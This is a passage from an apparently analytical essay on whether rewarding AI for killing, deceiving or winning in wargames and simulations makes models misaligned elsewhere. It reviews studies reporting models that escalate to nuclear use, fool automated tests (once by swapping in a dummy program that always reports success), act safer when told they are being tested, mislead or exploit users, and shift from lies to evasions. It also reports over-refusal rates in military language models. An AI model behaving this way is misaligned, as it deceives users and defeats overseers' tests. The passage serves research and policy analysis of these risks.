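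A constructed example shows why the sequence matters and what reinforcement learning can do with it. An enemy has several ships, worth 10 points each, and a radar station worth nothing. The planner has four missiles. While the radar works, a missile fired at a ship has a 30% chance of sinking it, and without the radar the chance is 90%. A missile fired at the radar destroys it half the time. Firing all four missiles at different ships earns, on average,

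$$4\times 0.3\times 10=12$$

points. Firing the first at the radar and the other three at ships earns

$$3\times(0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.3)\times 10=18.$$

A system that tries both approaches will learn to attack the radar station first, because the points it later earns for sinking ships also reinforce that first attack. An inspector who saw zero points for the radar station on the scoring list might conclude that the training gives the system no reason to kill the station's crew.

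The system doesn't have to be trained, though. Markoff says that Omega runs on a suite of small, specialised models whose methods range "from classical planning algorithms to deep reinforcement learning", according to Vincent (2026), in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*. A classical planning algorithm starts with a description of the situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. With four missiles, it could find the 18-point plan by working through the possibilities. It isn't trained, so it needs no playthroughs or rewards. A restriction on training environments would therefore cover only the learned parts of a hybrid like Omega, and a company could move some of the work into the other parts, though it is unclear how much. Search becomes very slow when the possibilities multiply, which is presumably why Smack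 uses reinforcement learning.

Omega's models are small enough to run on local computers when communications fail, and the company can retrain one without changing the others. These features are useful in a war, but they would also make a restriction harder to enforce. Large language models play only a narrow part. Defense One quotes Markoff saying that models like Claude cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space that strikes require. He has a competing product to sell, but writing well about war is indeed different from planning a strike in which munitions from several continents must hit their targets within ten seconds of a set time.

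The company announced $32 million of funding in March 2026, while the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Anthropic's models, and another $61 million in August. On October 26 it announced an agreement with US Special Operations Command, worth up to $7.5 million, to prototype Omega for planning joint campaigns. It already had prototype contracts with three services. According to Cerebral Valley, the Marine Corps was using the models to plan one to three months ahead, the Air Force to plan one to four days ahead, and the Navy to decide what to do right now. Markoff told Vincent that he expects Omega to go into production across several branches within months.

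The August money is for Alpha, a flexible screen worn on the forearm that would give troops Omega's options when they cannot reach their commanders. Markoff says the goal is for the AI to help the operator make better decisions, not to make them itself (Terrill, 2026, *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display*). That goal concerns how the AI is deployed, not what the simulator rewards. It also gets harder to meet as planning speeds up, because an officer who receives a new plan every few seconds has little time to find out why the radar station is on the list.

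### Air combat, from simulator to aircraft

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials ended in August 2020 with an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beating an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in five simulated fights to none. Pope, Ide and colleagues describe the Lockheed Martin agent that had come second in the tournament. The simulator gave the agents their opponent's exact position, an advantage no real pilot has.

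The next step was a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA announced the following April. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take over, but didn't have to during the dogfights. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights.

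Policies trained by reward in a simulator worked in real aircraft after considerable correction. The designers wanted this transfer, and the task stayed the same. This provides no evidence that a dogfighting policy does anything other than dogfight outside its simulator.

Companies and researchers outside the United States also develop AI agents for air combat. Saab announced in June 2025 that Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, had flown a Gripen E fighter in three tests, one of them against another real Gripen. Two of the air-combat reward functions compared earlier also come from other countries. The one with the "killing reward" is from Switzerland, and the one that rewards only a missile hit is from researchers in Harbin, China. Such papers show that researchers in several countries train agents on similar incentives, but they are poor evidence of what any country's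 armed forces have in service.

### AI opponents for human players

The US Marine Corps scheduled its online "Mindgame" tournament for December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors play against an AI adversary in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to the Marine Corps announcement, the AI will adapt during the game instead of following a script. The company Strategy Robot developed it using what the announcement describes as strategic reasoning and computational game theory. After each game, players can discuss their mistakes with a language model.

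The announcement doesn't explain how the company developed the opponent's skill. Programs based on game theory often get their strategies from self-play. If Strategy Robot used self-play, the opponent comes from an environment that rewards destroying simulated forces with crews aboard, and the incentive definition would cover it. The purpose definition would not, because everyone in the tournament applied to be there and the aim is to make them better officers. The purpose definition seems to give the more sensible answer here, although people outside the Marine Corps would also be interested in a program that has become very good at defeating an American carrier group.

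Air Force plans make the three uses even harder to separate. In November 2025 the service asked companies for wargaming systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" and act on their own in real time, playing against each other, against people or alongside people. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's Studies and Analysis division, said on November 30, 2026 that it would use AI for both "blue" (American) and "red" (enemy) forces. He also suggested building personas of commanders and operators to simulate the fog of war, which planners don't know how to represent even for their own side.

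The same wargame simulation could serve three purposes in one week. On Monday its AI agents play each other so that analysts can compare plans, on Tuesday they play against officers, and on Wednesday an engineer uses the recorded games to update the agents. Only Wednesday's work trains the AI, and it requires no change to the simulation. A restriction on wargames would cover all three uses, whereas one that applied only to parameter updates would correctly cover just the third. However, an inspector who visited on Tuesday would not see any updates taking place.

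### Language models in simulated crises

Snow Globe is a wargaming system that uses prompts to direct already trained language models. It was built by In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) describe a game they ran with the CIA in April 2025. Six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant that had an assigned temperament, such as "Pacifist" or "Aggressor". The software can also play allies and adversaries, invent new events and judge the outcome of a move. In earlier tests, the small model Mistral 7B tended towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character called for something else.

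Most other studies have found the opposite tendency. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. Each model made 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting as two. The table gives the share of those appearances in which each model reached each level.

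| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it should. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, while Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately.

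Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a token gesture to surrender, and no model picked one. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting line, which they did in 6.9% of decisions. They de-escalated only by using less violence. Payne finds this puzzling, and suggests either that training has somehow made escalation learnable but not capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

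GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost every time. With a deadline, it used them in all of its appearances and won 75%. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

A much larger test produced lower numbers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, at 1.9%, but it also chose "no escalation" most often, at 58%.

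Part of the gap comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use in 1.9% of turns, and each turn were independent of the others, it would do so at least once in

$$1-0.981^{16}\approx 26\%$$

of games. That is a lot more than 1.9%, but still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne observed. The rest presumably comes from the situations. In a long game each side reacts to the other's last escalation, and somebody has to lose.

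Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Researchers who run only 21 games, or three, could easily mistake this kind of variation for a stable tendency of the model.

### Where the escalation comes from

Two 2026 essays in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* give conflicting explanations of the cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace it to the models' training data. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to back down or how to end a nuclear war. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence works only if the other side believes the threat. Officials therefore overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and their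 private doubts never reach the training data. Panda and Reddie also think it reasonable to suspect the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model using human ratings of its answers.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected escalation but didn't find it at first. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let each side set its own agenda. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. They hypothesize that escalation comes from the game's objectives, "not model disposition".

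League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say these runs can't settle whether the objective made a difference. For example, if there were three runs with the objective and three without, nuclear weapons might appear in exactly the three with it. Even if the objective had no effect, three nuclear runs out of six would fall this way one time in 20. Their games also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and nobody knows how much that contributed. A few hundred runs of each combination of menu or free text, with and without an objective, would answer most of these questions and would be cheap compared with any wargame that needs human players.

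The two explanations are compatible, however. A model trained on a great deal of Schelling and Kahn may learn from those texts that states get their way through threats, but use that knowledge only when it is told to play a state that must achieve its goals.

Other studies also find that behaviour depends on both the situation and the model. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, a prompt that emphasised coercion raised the share of escalatory actions across eight models from 10.7% to 28.6%. In the English-language runs, a prompt about fundamental rules of international law brought it back down to 10.9%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presents a board game in which a nuclear launch is always the winning move, and varies only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended the strike far less often when they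 had to reason in Japanese. But models also differ when the prompts are identical, as the range from 8% to 23% shows, and those differences must come from how their developers made them.

People escalate in these games too. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both the models and the human participants chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the humans were somewhere in the middle of the range. Some of the models' apparent tendency to escalate may be what almost any player does when a crisis gets worse, but that doesn't explain all of it. In an earlier US–China wargame that Jensen and colleagues summarise, language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts facing the same decisions.

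No developer is publicly known to have rewarded any of these models for winning a war, yet most of them escalate. Wargame training is therefore not the only cause, and banning it would not change this behaviour. Anyone with access to a model can also type in an objective like Red's after training has ended.

The studies don't show that wargame training would be harmless, because none of them ran both a model and a copy trained on a reward for winning through the same crises. The results give some reason to worry about such training, since a general-purpose model already produces threats and nuclear strikes in these settings. In Payne's games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more, and training it on those wins would have made the escalation more likely.

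The wording of a safety test can change how models respond to it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. All 20 models gave lower scores. The added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models and civilian deaths on the other three, but with it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. A regulator who tells models that they are in a safety test may therefore get results that don't show how they behave otherwise.

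### Military language models and refusals

Some developers of military language models worry instead that the models refuse to help. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds such models, used questions written by US Army veterans to measure how often models refuse legitimate questions from soldiers. Across 31 public models and three military ones, outright refusal rates reached as high as 98.2%, and rates of evasive answers ranged from zero to 21.3%. They argue that closed military models should refuse nothing.

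*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found few refusals, probably because its questions differed from the veterans'. The veterans wrote questions that they expected a model to consider unsafe, whereas *ARMOR 2025* used 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, checked by hand to avoid violent content. Even then, a few models refused questions because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". A soldier who needs to understand a terrorist tactic to survive it can fairly object to filters that work this way.

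Refusals are one of the few ways a general-purpose model's own training can stop a user from doing harm, and a military developer who removes all of them is deliberately changing the model's disposition, even without a wargame. Knowing the rules of war is not a substitute. The best models in Johns and colleagues' test answered about 95% of the questions correctly, including ones on when an attack may go ahead despite the risk to civilians. That score measures capability, not what a model gives weight to when it decides whether to go to war. For most of the models Chupilkin tested, that was the chance of winning, unless he mentioned alignment.

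## Whether behaviour learned in such environments carries over outside them

The alignment case for a restriction holds only if a model rewarded for deceiving or killing opponents becomes more inclined to deceive or harm people in other situations. A model that lies only in party games, for example, poses little danger.

Behaviour can carry over to tasks that are more or less like the one it was learned on. Suppose a developer trains a model to sell headphones and it learns to exaggerate. It may also exaggerate when selling cameras, which is the same task with a new product. It may make things up in a campaign speech, a different task with a similar purpose. Or it may mislead people who want help with a tax form, where it has nothing to sell. The alignment worry is mostly about this last kind of carry-over, but many of the experiments with rewards have gone no further than the first.

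### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence on whether learned behaviour carries over to unrelated tasks comes from an experiment that involved no game or reward. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests. The model learned to imitate answers that consisted of code with a security hole and no warning about it. Afterwards it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman.

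Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. The rate of such behaviour rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost none. Other teams produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%.

The comparison models are the most informative part for games. One was trained on secure code, another was trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and a third was trained on the same insecure code, but in response to users who had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. None of them became broadly misaligned in the same way. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is the intent implied by the training examples, and not just their content. An assistant that hides a flaw in its code seems to want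 to harm its user, whereas one that writes the same code on request doesn't.

The second comparison also bears on military language models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) raises the possibility that a defence ministry could fine-tune a model to refuse less and get one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. The comparison model that learned not to refuse complied with harmful requests but didn't become deceptive or destructive like that. The evidence is mixed, though, because Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, cite an earlier study in which simple training against refusals did cause some emergent misalignment.

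All this is only indirect evidence about rewards in games. When a model learns from examples, training pushes it towards bad answers that somebody else wrote, even if it would never have produced them itself. A reward can only reinforce what the model already does, and it contains far less information than an example.

In games, the model also has permission to deceive. The prompt assigns it the role of a Werewolf, and every player knows from the rules that Werewolves lie. This looks much more like the case where the user asked for insecure code than the one where the user received it unknowingly. A strike planner that destroys an enemy squad on an officer's orders also has a kind of permission. A sales simulator is different if the developer instructs the model to be honest and then rewards it for sales it made by lying.

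If the hypothesis about intent is right and applies to rewards as well as examples, the amount of violence in an environment may affect carry-over less than whether the model wins by doing something it has reason to think is wrong. A rule aimed at simulated killing could then target the wrong environments for preventing carry-over, though both assumptions are very uncertain.

### Rewards instead of examples

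Rewards can cause emergent misalignment too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which one language model graded another's answers and rewarded inaccurate ones. The trained models became misaligned in many domains, and the effect was stronger in "helpful-only" models than in safety-trained ones. A score alone was enough to cause this, so the paper suggests that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

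*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why training would find that representation. A model trained on one bad habit can learn only that habit or become worse in general. Both solutions exist inside the model, but the general one fits the training data better, is more robust to perturbation, and has more influence on how the model handles the kind of text it was pretrained on. Training therefore tends to produce the general solution unless something prevents it.

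This reasoning may not extend to games. Language models learn from texts that include many people who bluff at cards but are honest at work, so lying when a game calls for it is probably a familiar pattern, and easy to learn without becoming dishonest elsewhere. It is much less familiar for someone to write insecure code for people who trust them but behave decently otherwise.

Yudelson and Ivanov found no broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat at programming. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they trained two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, in coding environments whose automatic tests a model could fool. Both learned to fool them. Sometimes a model even replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating spread to environments the models had never trained in, including a chess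 one, though it was patchy and the models often gave up after one attempt. But training made essentially no difference to how the models answered the questions Betley and colleagues had used, or to their results on six tests for behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. This held even when Yudelson and Ivanov added prompts that forbade cheating in the strongest terms, which should have made the cheating look more like wrongdoing.

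Both models do become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks rather than a character. They acknowledge that their training may have been too weak and that nearly all their environments involved software.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests that tricks spread more broadly. It describes four "vulnerability games", environments with loopholes that nobody pointed out to the models. The models often learned to exploit them anyway. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, the exploits could be applied to new tasks and taught to other models. These findings still only show exploits spreading to other settings that have loopholes.

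Khursheed and colleagues found that the behaviour partly carried over. They trained the small model gpt-oss-20b, and versions of it that they had first trained to follow a written set of rules, in two separate runs. One run rewarded answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems, and the other rewarded cheating on programming tasks. After the first, every model took harmful actions more often in a test where it acts as an agent. After the second, the rise was slight. Flagrant emergent misalignment, such as talk of enslaving humans, stayed near zero throughout. One version also lied more after learning to cheat, but lying also rose after ordinary bug-fixing training in environments that weren't deliberately made cheatable, so the cheating may not have caused the increase.

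The results may differ because a wrong answer misleads a user, while a fooled test program has no interests. That would fit the hypothesis about intent, but it remains a guess because the experiments also differ in models, training methods and amount of training. Learning about rewards for defeating people requires studying environments that include people, or at least simulated people.

### Winning over customers, voters and readers

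*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a real experiment much like the constructed sales simulator described earlier. El and Zou trained two models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The prompts told the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people said which one they preferred. Another language model played these people, with a different personality for each. The training then made the more popular message more likely. In the update worked out for Werewolves, the winning message would have a weight of 1 and the losing one a weight of 0. A second version of the method also trained the model to predict what the audience would say about the messages.

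The audience never rewarded messages for being dishonest, and probably couldn't have recognised dishonesty, since it saw only the messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages from each model against the original product description, biography or article. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before training and after the second version of the training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
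| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

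Nine of the ten rates went up. That is a consistent pattern, and it appeared in models that had instructions to be truthful.

The 189% rise in the paper's abstract is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts with disinformation per 1,024 test articles to about 49. That increase is too large to be luck in the choice of articles, but it is only a change from very rare to fairly rare. Llama's count fell from about 80 posts to about 57, so even after training, Qwen made things up less often than Llama did before or after. The combined rate for the two models rose only slightly, from 4.7% to 5.2%. El and Zou report an average relative change of +71% for this problem, over both models and both versions of the training, because a percentage increase from a tiny base outweighs a percentage decrease from a larger one.

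The title refers to a bargain in which a model trades honesty for success, but two of the results don't fit it. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. After the simpler version of the training, Qwen's sales pitches only tied with those of the untrained model, winning 50.08% of the time, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. That is an increase from roughly 9 pitches to 15, which could be chance. Alternatively, fine-tuning a model on its own messages may make it slightly less accurate, however the messages are chosen. Training a copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from competition.

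The test messages concern new products, candidates and articles, but the tasks are the same three used in training. The experiment shows that rewarding persuasion can produce dishonesty inside the environment that nobody asked for. It doesn't show whether the trained Qwen would mislead people in an unrelated task, such as helping with a tax form. Persuasive skill did carry over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested, where human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

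Averages of this kind can hide a model that treats some people well and others badly. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined this possibility in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO, the method used for Werewolves, to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A language model played the user and predicted the user's satisfaction, and this prediction was the reward. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they were happiest with an answer that would harm them in the long run.

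In one exchange, a 23-year-old who wants to be a fashion model asks the trained chatbot whether to take up smoking to stay thin. The chatbot calls the idea smart and tells them to "Go for it!" When a tired new parent asks about smoking and stress, the same chatbot suggests relaxation techniques and a talk with a healthcare provider.

A separate language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation, which in the political environment meant echoing the user's ideology. The measure of interest is the gap

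$$\text{gap}(t)=H_{\text{gameable}}(t)-H_{\text{other}}(t)$$

where $H$ is the average score at training step $t$, and Eshuijs and colleagues took the largest gap that each model reached during its 300 steps. They then compared the ranking of the models by gap with their ranking by size. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that every larger model exploits users more than every smaller one, and −1 would mean the reverse.

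| Environment | The model's role | Sign that a user is gameable | Correlation of gap with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Therapist | The prompt says so | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | General assistant | The user's writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | General assistant | The user's writing style | +0.72 |

So larger models were safer in one environment and more exploitative in the other two, even though Therapy Talk and Action Advice both involve users tempted to do something harmful. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The relationship came close to the one in Therapy Talk only after they also described the user as vulnerable in the prompt and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models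 seem to be better both at responding to an explicit reason for caution and at noticing that someone wants to hear "yes".

The larger models in Therapy Talk were safer because of earlier safety training, not because of their size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The difference wasn't visible beforehand, since three of the Qwen models started with a gap of zero and one of them ended up worse than models a fraction of its size.

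This is a problem for the incentive definition. By design, a gameable user in these environments can reward a safe answer, such as a friendly question, as highly as a harmful one. The gain from harm, $G$, is then zero, and a rule based on it would not restrict any of the three environments. Several models still learned to exploit people in them, because training can reinforce a harmful strategy that works even when a harmless one would work as well. A rule-maker would need to look at what models actually learn in an environment as well as the best scores possible in it.

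Eshuijs and colleagues measured exploitation only inside the environments, using simulated users and small models that are several generations old. Their result still matters for measuring carry-over, because a tester who sounds sensible and cautious might see no change in a model that has learned to exploit people who don't.

### Deceiving the other players

The party games described at the start provide the most direct evidence, because He and colleagues tested their trained model in conversations unrelated to games. They first trained their main model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, to imitate strong players' winning turns, then used reinforcement learning on Werewolves and two other hidden-role games.

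They tested the model outside the games with AI-LieDar, a set of 290 dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to keep quiet about bad news. For example, a seller might know that a product's zipper is faulty. The table shows how the model behaved at four stages. The two game columns give the share of the hidden side's speeches that accuse a player the speaker knows is innocent, and the share that state something the speaker knows is false.

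| Stage | Frames an innocent (games) | Known falsehood (games) | Truthful (dialogues) | Partial lie (dialogues) | Outright lie (dialogues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 17% | 20% | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winners | 22% | 13% | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 34% | 8% | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 40% | 7% | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

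During reinforcement learning, framing of innocents in the games rose from 22% to 40%, while known falsehoods fell from 13% to 7%. Both changes make sense as ways of winning. Other players may be able to check a Werewolf's factual claim against the votes and deaths so far, but nothing in the game's record can refute an accusation such as "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious".

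The same preference then appeared in the dialogues. Outright lies fell from 47% to 31%, while partial lies, which conceal or dodge the problem, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers didn't change significantly.

An evasive answer leaves the customer some chance of noticing and asking again. But evasions are also harder to catch and prove than lies, both for a customer and for a company that monitors its own chatbot. The model did not become more dishonest across the board, although emergent misalignment would lead one to expect that. Imitating the winners, some of whom won by lying, raised its truthfulness in the dialogues from 15.5% to 26.2%.

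The skill of deceiving carried over less well than the style. As the hidden side, the model raised its win rate against its training opponent from 52% to 74% over the first 180 updates. Against an opponent it had never met, its win rate was 37.5% both before and after. Players on the majority side, who have to find the liars, improved against both opponents. In this case, the model's disposition changed outside the environment, but its general ability to deceive improved little.

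There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The largest shift appeared after 240 updates, when the model had begun to overfit. Its win rate in three games it hadn't trained on had fallen from 54% to 45%, and a sensible developer would have kept the earlier version. At 180 updates, the drop in outright lies could be due to chance if the dialogues are treated as independent samples, though the rise in partial lies probably isn't. The trained model also did nothing on about 4% of its turns in the dialogues. The same language model played the human and did the judging. The dialogue test also lacks a comparison with a model trained for equally long on something harmless. Given Khursheed and colleagues' experience with bug-fixing, it would be useful to know how 240 updates on arithmetic affect a model's candour.

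Models don't always learn such games. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also rewarded models for winning hidden-role games and got unstable results. In their version of Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point but finished at 0.38, where 1 would mean winning every game. He and colleagues began with imitation and compared eight playthroughs of the same starting position, which may be why their model did better. Zhang and colleagues had more success when they rewarded particular skills, such as moving other players' votes towards a chosen target. A developer who wants a persuasive model may therefore reward influence over others directly, which is easier for an inspector to spot than a reward for winning.

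### No test with killing

No published experiment seems to have rewarded a general-purpose model for killing in simulated combat and then examined how it behaves elsewhere. Werewolves comes closest, but it is still quite different because it doesn't reward the killing itself and the model mostly practises talking.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. A researcher would need a wargame that a language model can play in text, and several copies of the same model, trained for the same number of updates:

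- One copy earns points for destroying enemy units with soldiers in them.
- Another plays the identical game with identical points, but the units are coloured tokens and the text never mentions people.
- A third plays the original game and earns points for getting civilians out.
- The last fixes software bugs.

The trained models and the untrained original would then all answer ordinary questions, go through dialogues like those about the zipper, and play leaders in crises like Payne's.

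If only the copy trained to kill simulated soldiers behaved worse outside training, that would supply the evidence now missing for a restriction on rewarding simulated killing. If the copy trained with tokens got equally worse, the cause would be competition rather than killing, and a rule covering only simulations with people in them would miss it. If the bug-fixing copy also got worse, the cause would be something about reinforcement learning in general. If no copy got worse, the case for a restriction would have to depend on the risk of misuse, at least for models and training like these.

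The test needs a fair number of answers, because serious misbehaviour is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1=1\%$ to $p_2=2\%$ at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 2{,}300$$

answers from each of the two models being compared. That is cheap. The larger expense is that each version needs several training runs, since runs differ by luck. When He and colleagues repeated a lighter version of their training ten times, win rates in unfamiliar games ranged from 41% to 51%.

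Model size also matters. El and Zou, Eshuijs and colleagues, and He and colleagues (in their dialogue test) used models with at most 14 billion parameters, while Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was strongest in the most capable models they tried. Weak carry-over in a small model is therefore only mildly reassuring about a large one. Yudelson and Ivanov's null result is more reassuring on this point because their models were much larger, but their environments included no people.

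### Why narrow policies are different

Nearly everything above concerns language models, while most of the combat simulators described earlier train narrow policies, whose dispositions can hardly carry over to other tasks. AGAMOTTO's policy, for example, cannot receive a question about a tax form or produce an answer. It also never learned from human writing, so it has no representation of villains, honesty or harm that training could strengthen. A language model represents all of these in the same parameters it uses for everything else, so training it on one task can shift its behaviour in others.

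A narrow policy does retain some of what it learned when its surroundings change. Capability can carry over, as it did from the dogfight simulators to a real F-16. So can goals, in a limited sense. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then went through a second stage with a different object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice that its rewards had never taught it how to make, and recorded which object it reached first. Often the agent had never seen either object before.

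The agents could have wandered about at random, but their choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent prefers object A to object B as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 1 means about 73%. With 24 objects there are 276 possible pairs. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on red crosses would tend to go for a blue cross before a red ring. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even when the second stage never rewarded them.

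Learned behaviour that carries over could be lethal in a weapon. If a drone's policy learns to pursue boxy armoured vehicles and is later retrained to pursue missile launchers, it might still pursue boxy vehicles, including buses. This is a real hazard of training in combat simulators. But the policy does only one thing, so the range of likely errors is similarly narrow. Here the error would be pursuing the wrong object, and engineers can look for it by showing the policy buses.

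Nobody can write down such a list for a general-purpose model. If early goals persist in language models as they do in maze agents, safety training that follows wargames might not remove everything the model learned from them. The maze results are weak evidence for this, and developers would have to test it on language models.

Whether behaviour carries over depends on the system being trained, not the simulator. A language model could train in AGAMOTTO's mock village, with the same reward values, if somebody described the positions to it in words and let it give the squad its orders. If a rule is based on the risk that dispositions carry over, there is reason for it to cover that training run and almost none for it to cover Corbett's original, even though an army would be more likely to use the original to plan an attack.

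## Whether the effects can be contained without a restriction

An army might want a language model that fights ruthlessly in a wargame but can also be trusted to draft a letter to a soldier's family. If training could reliably produce such a model, there would be less reason to restrict the wargame. Researchers have tested several ways to confine bad behaviour to the setting where a model learned it, but most of these tests concern emergent misalignment in models that imitated bad examples, not in models rewarded for winning a simulated war.

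### Mixing in harmless data

Training on bad examples alone tends to make a model worse in general. Adding harmless examples works against this, because a generally bad model fits them poorly.

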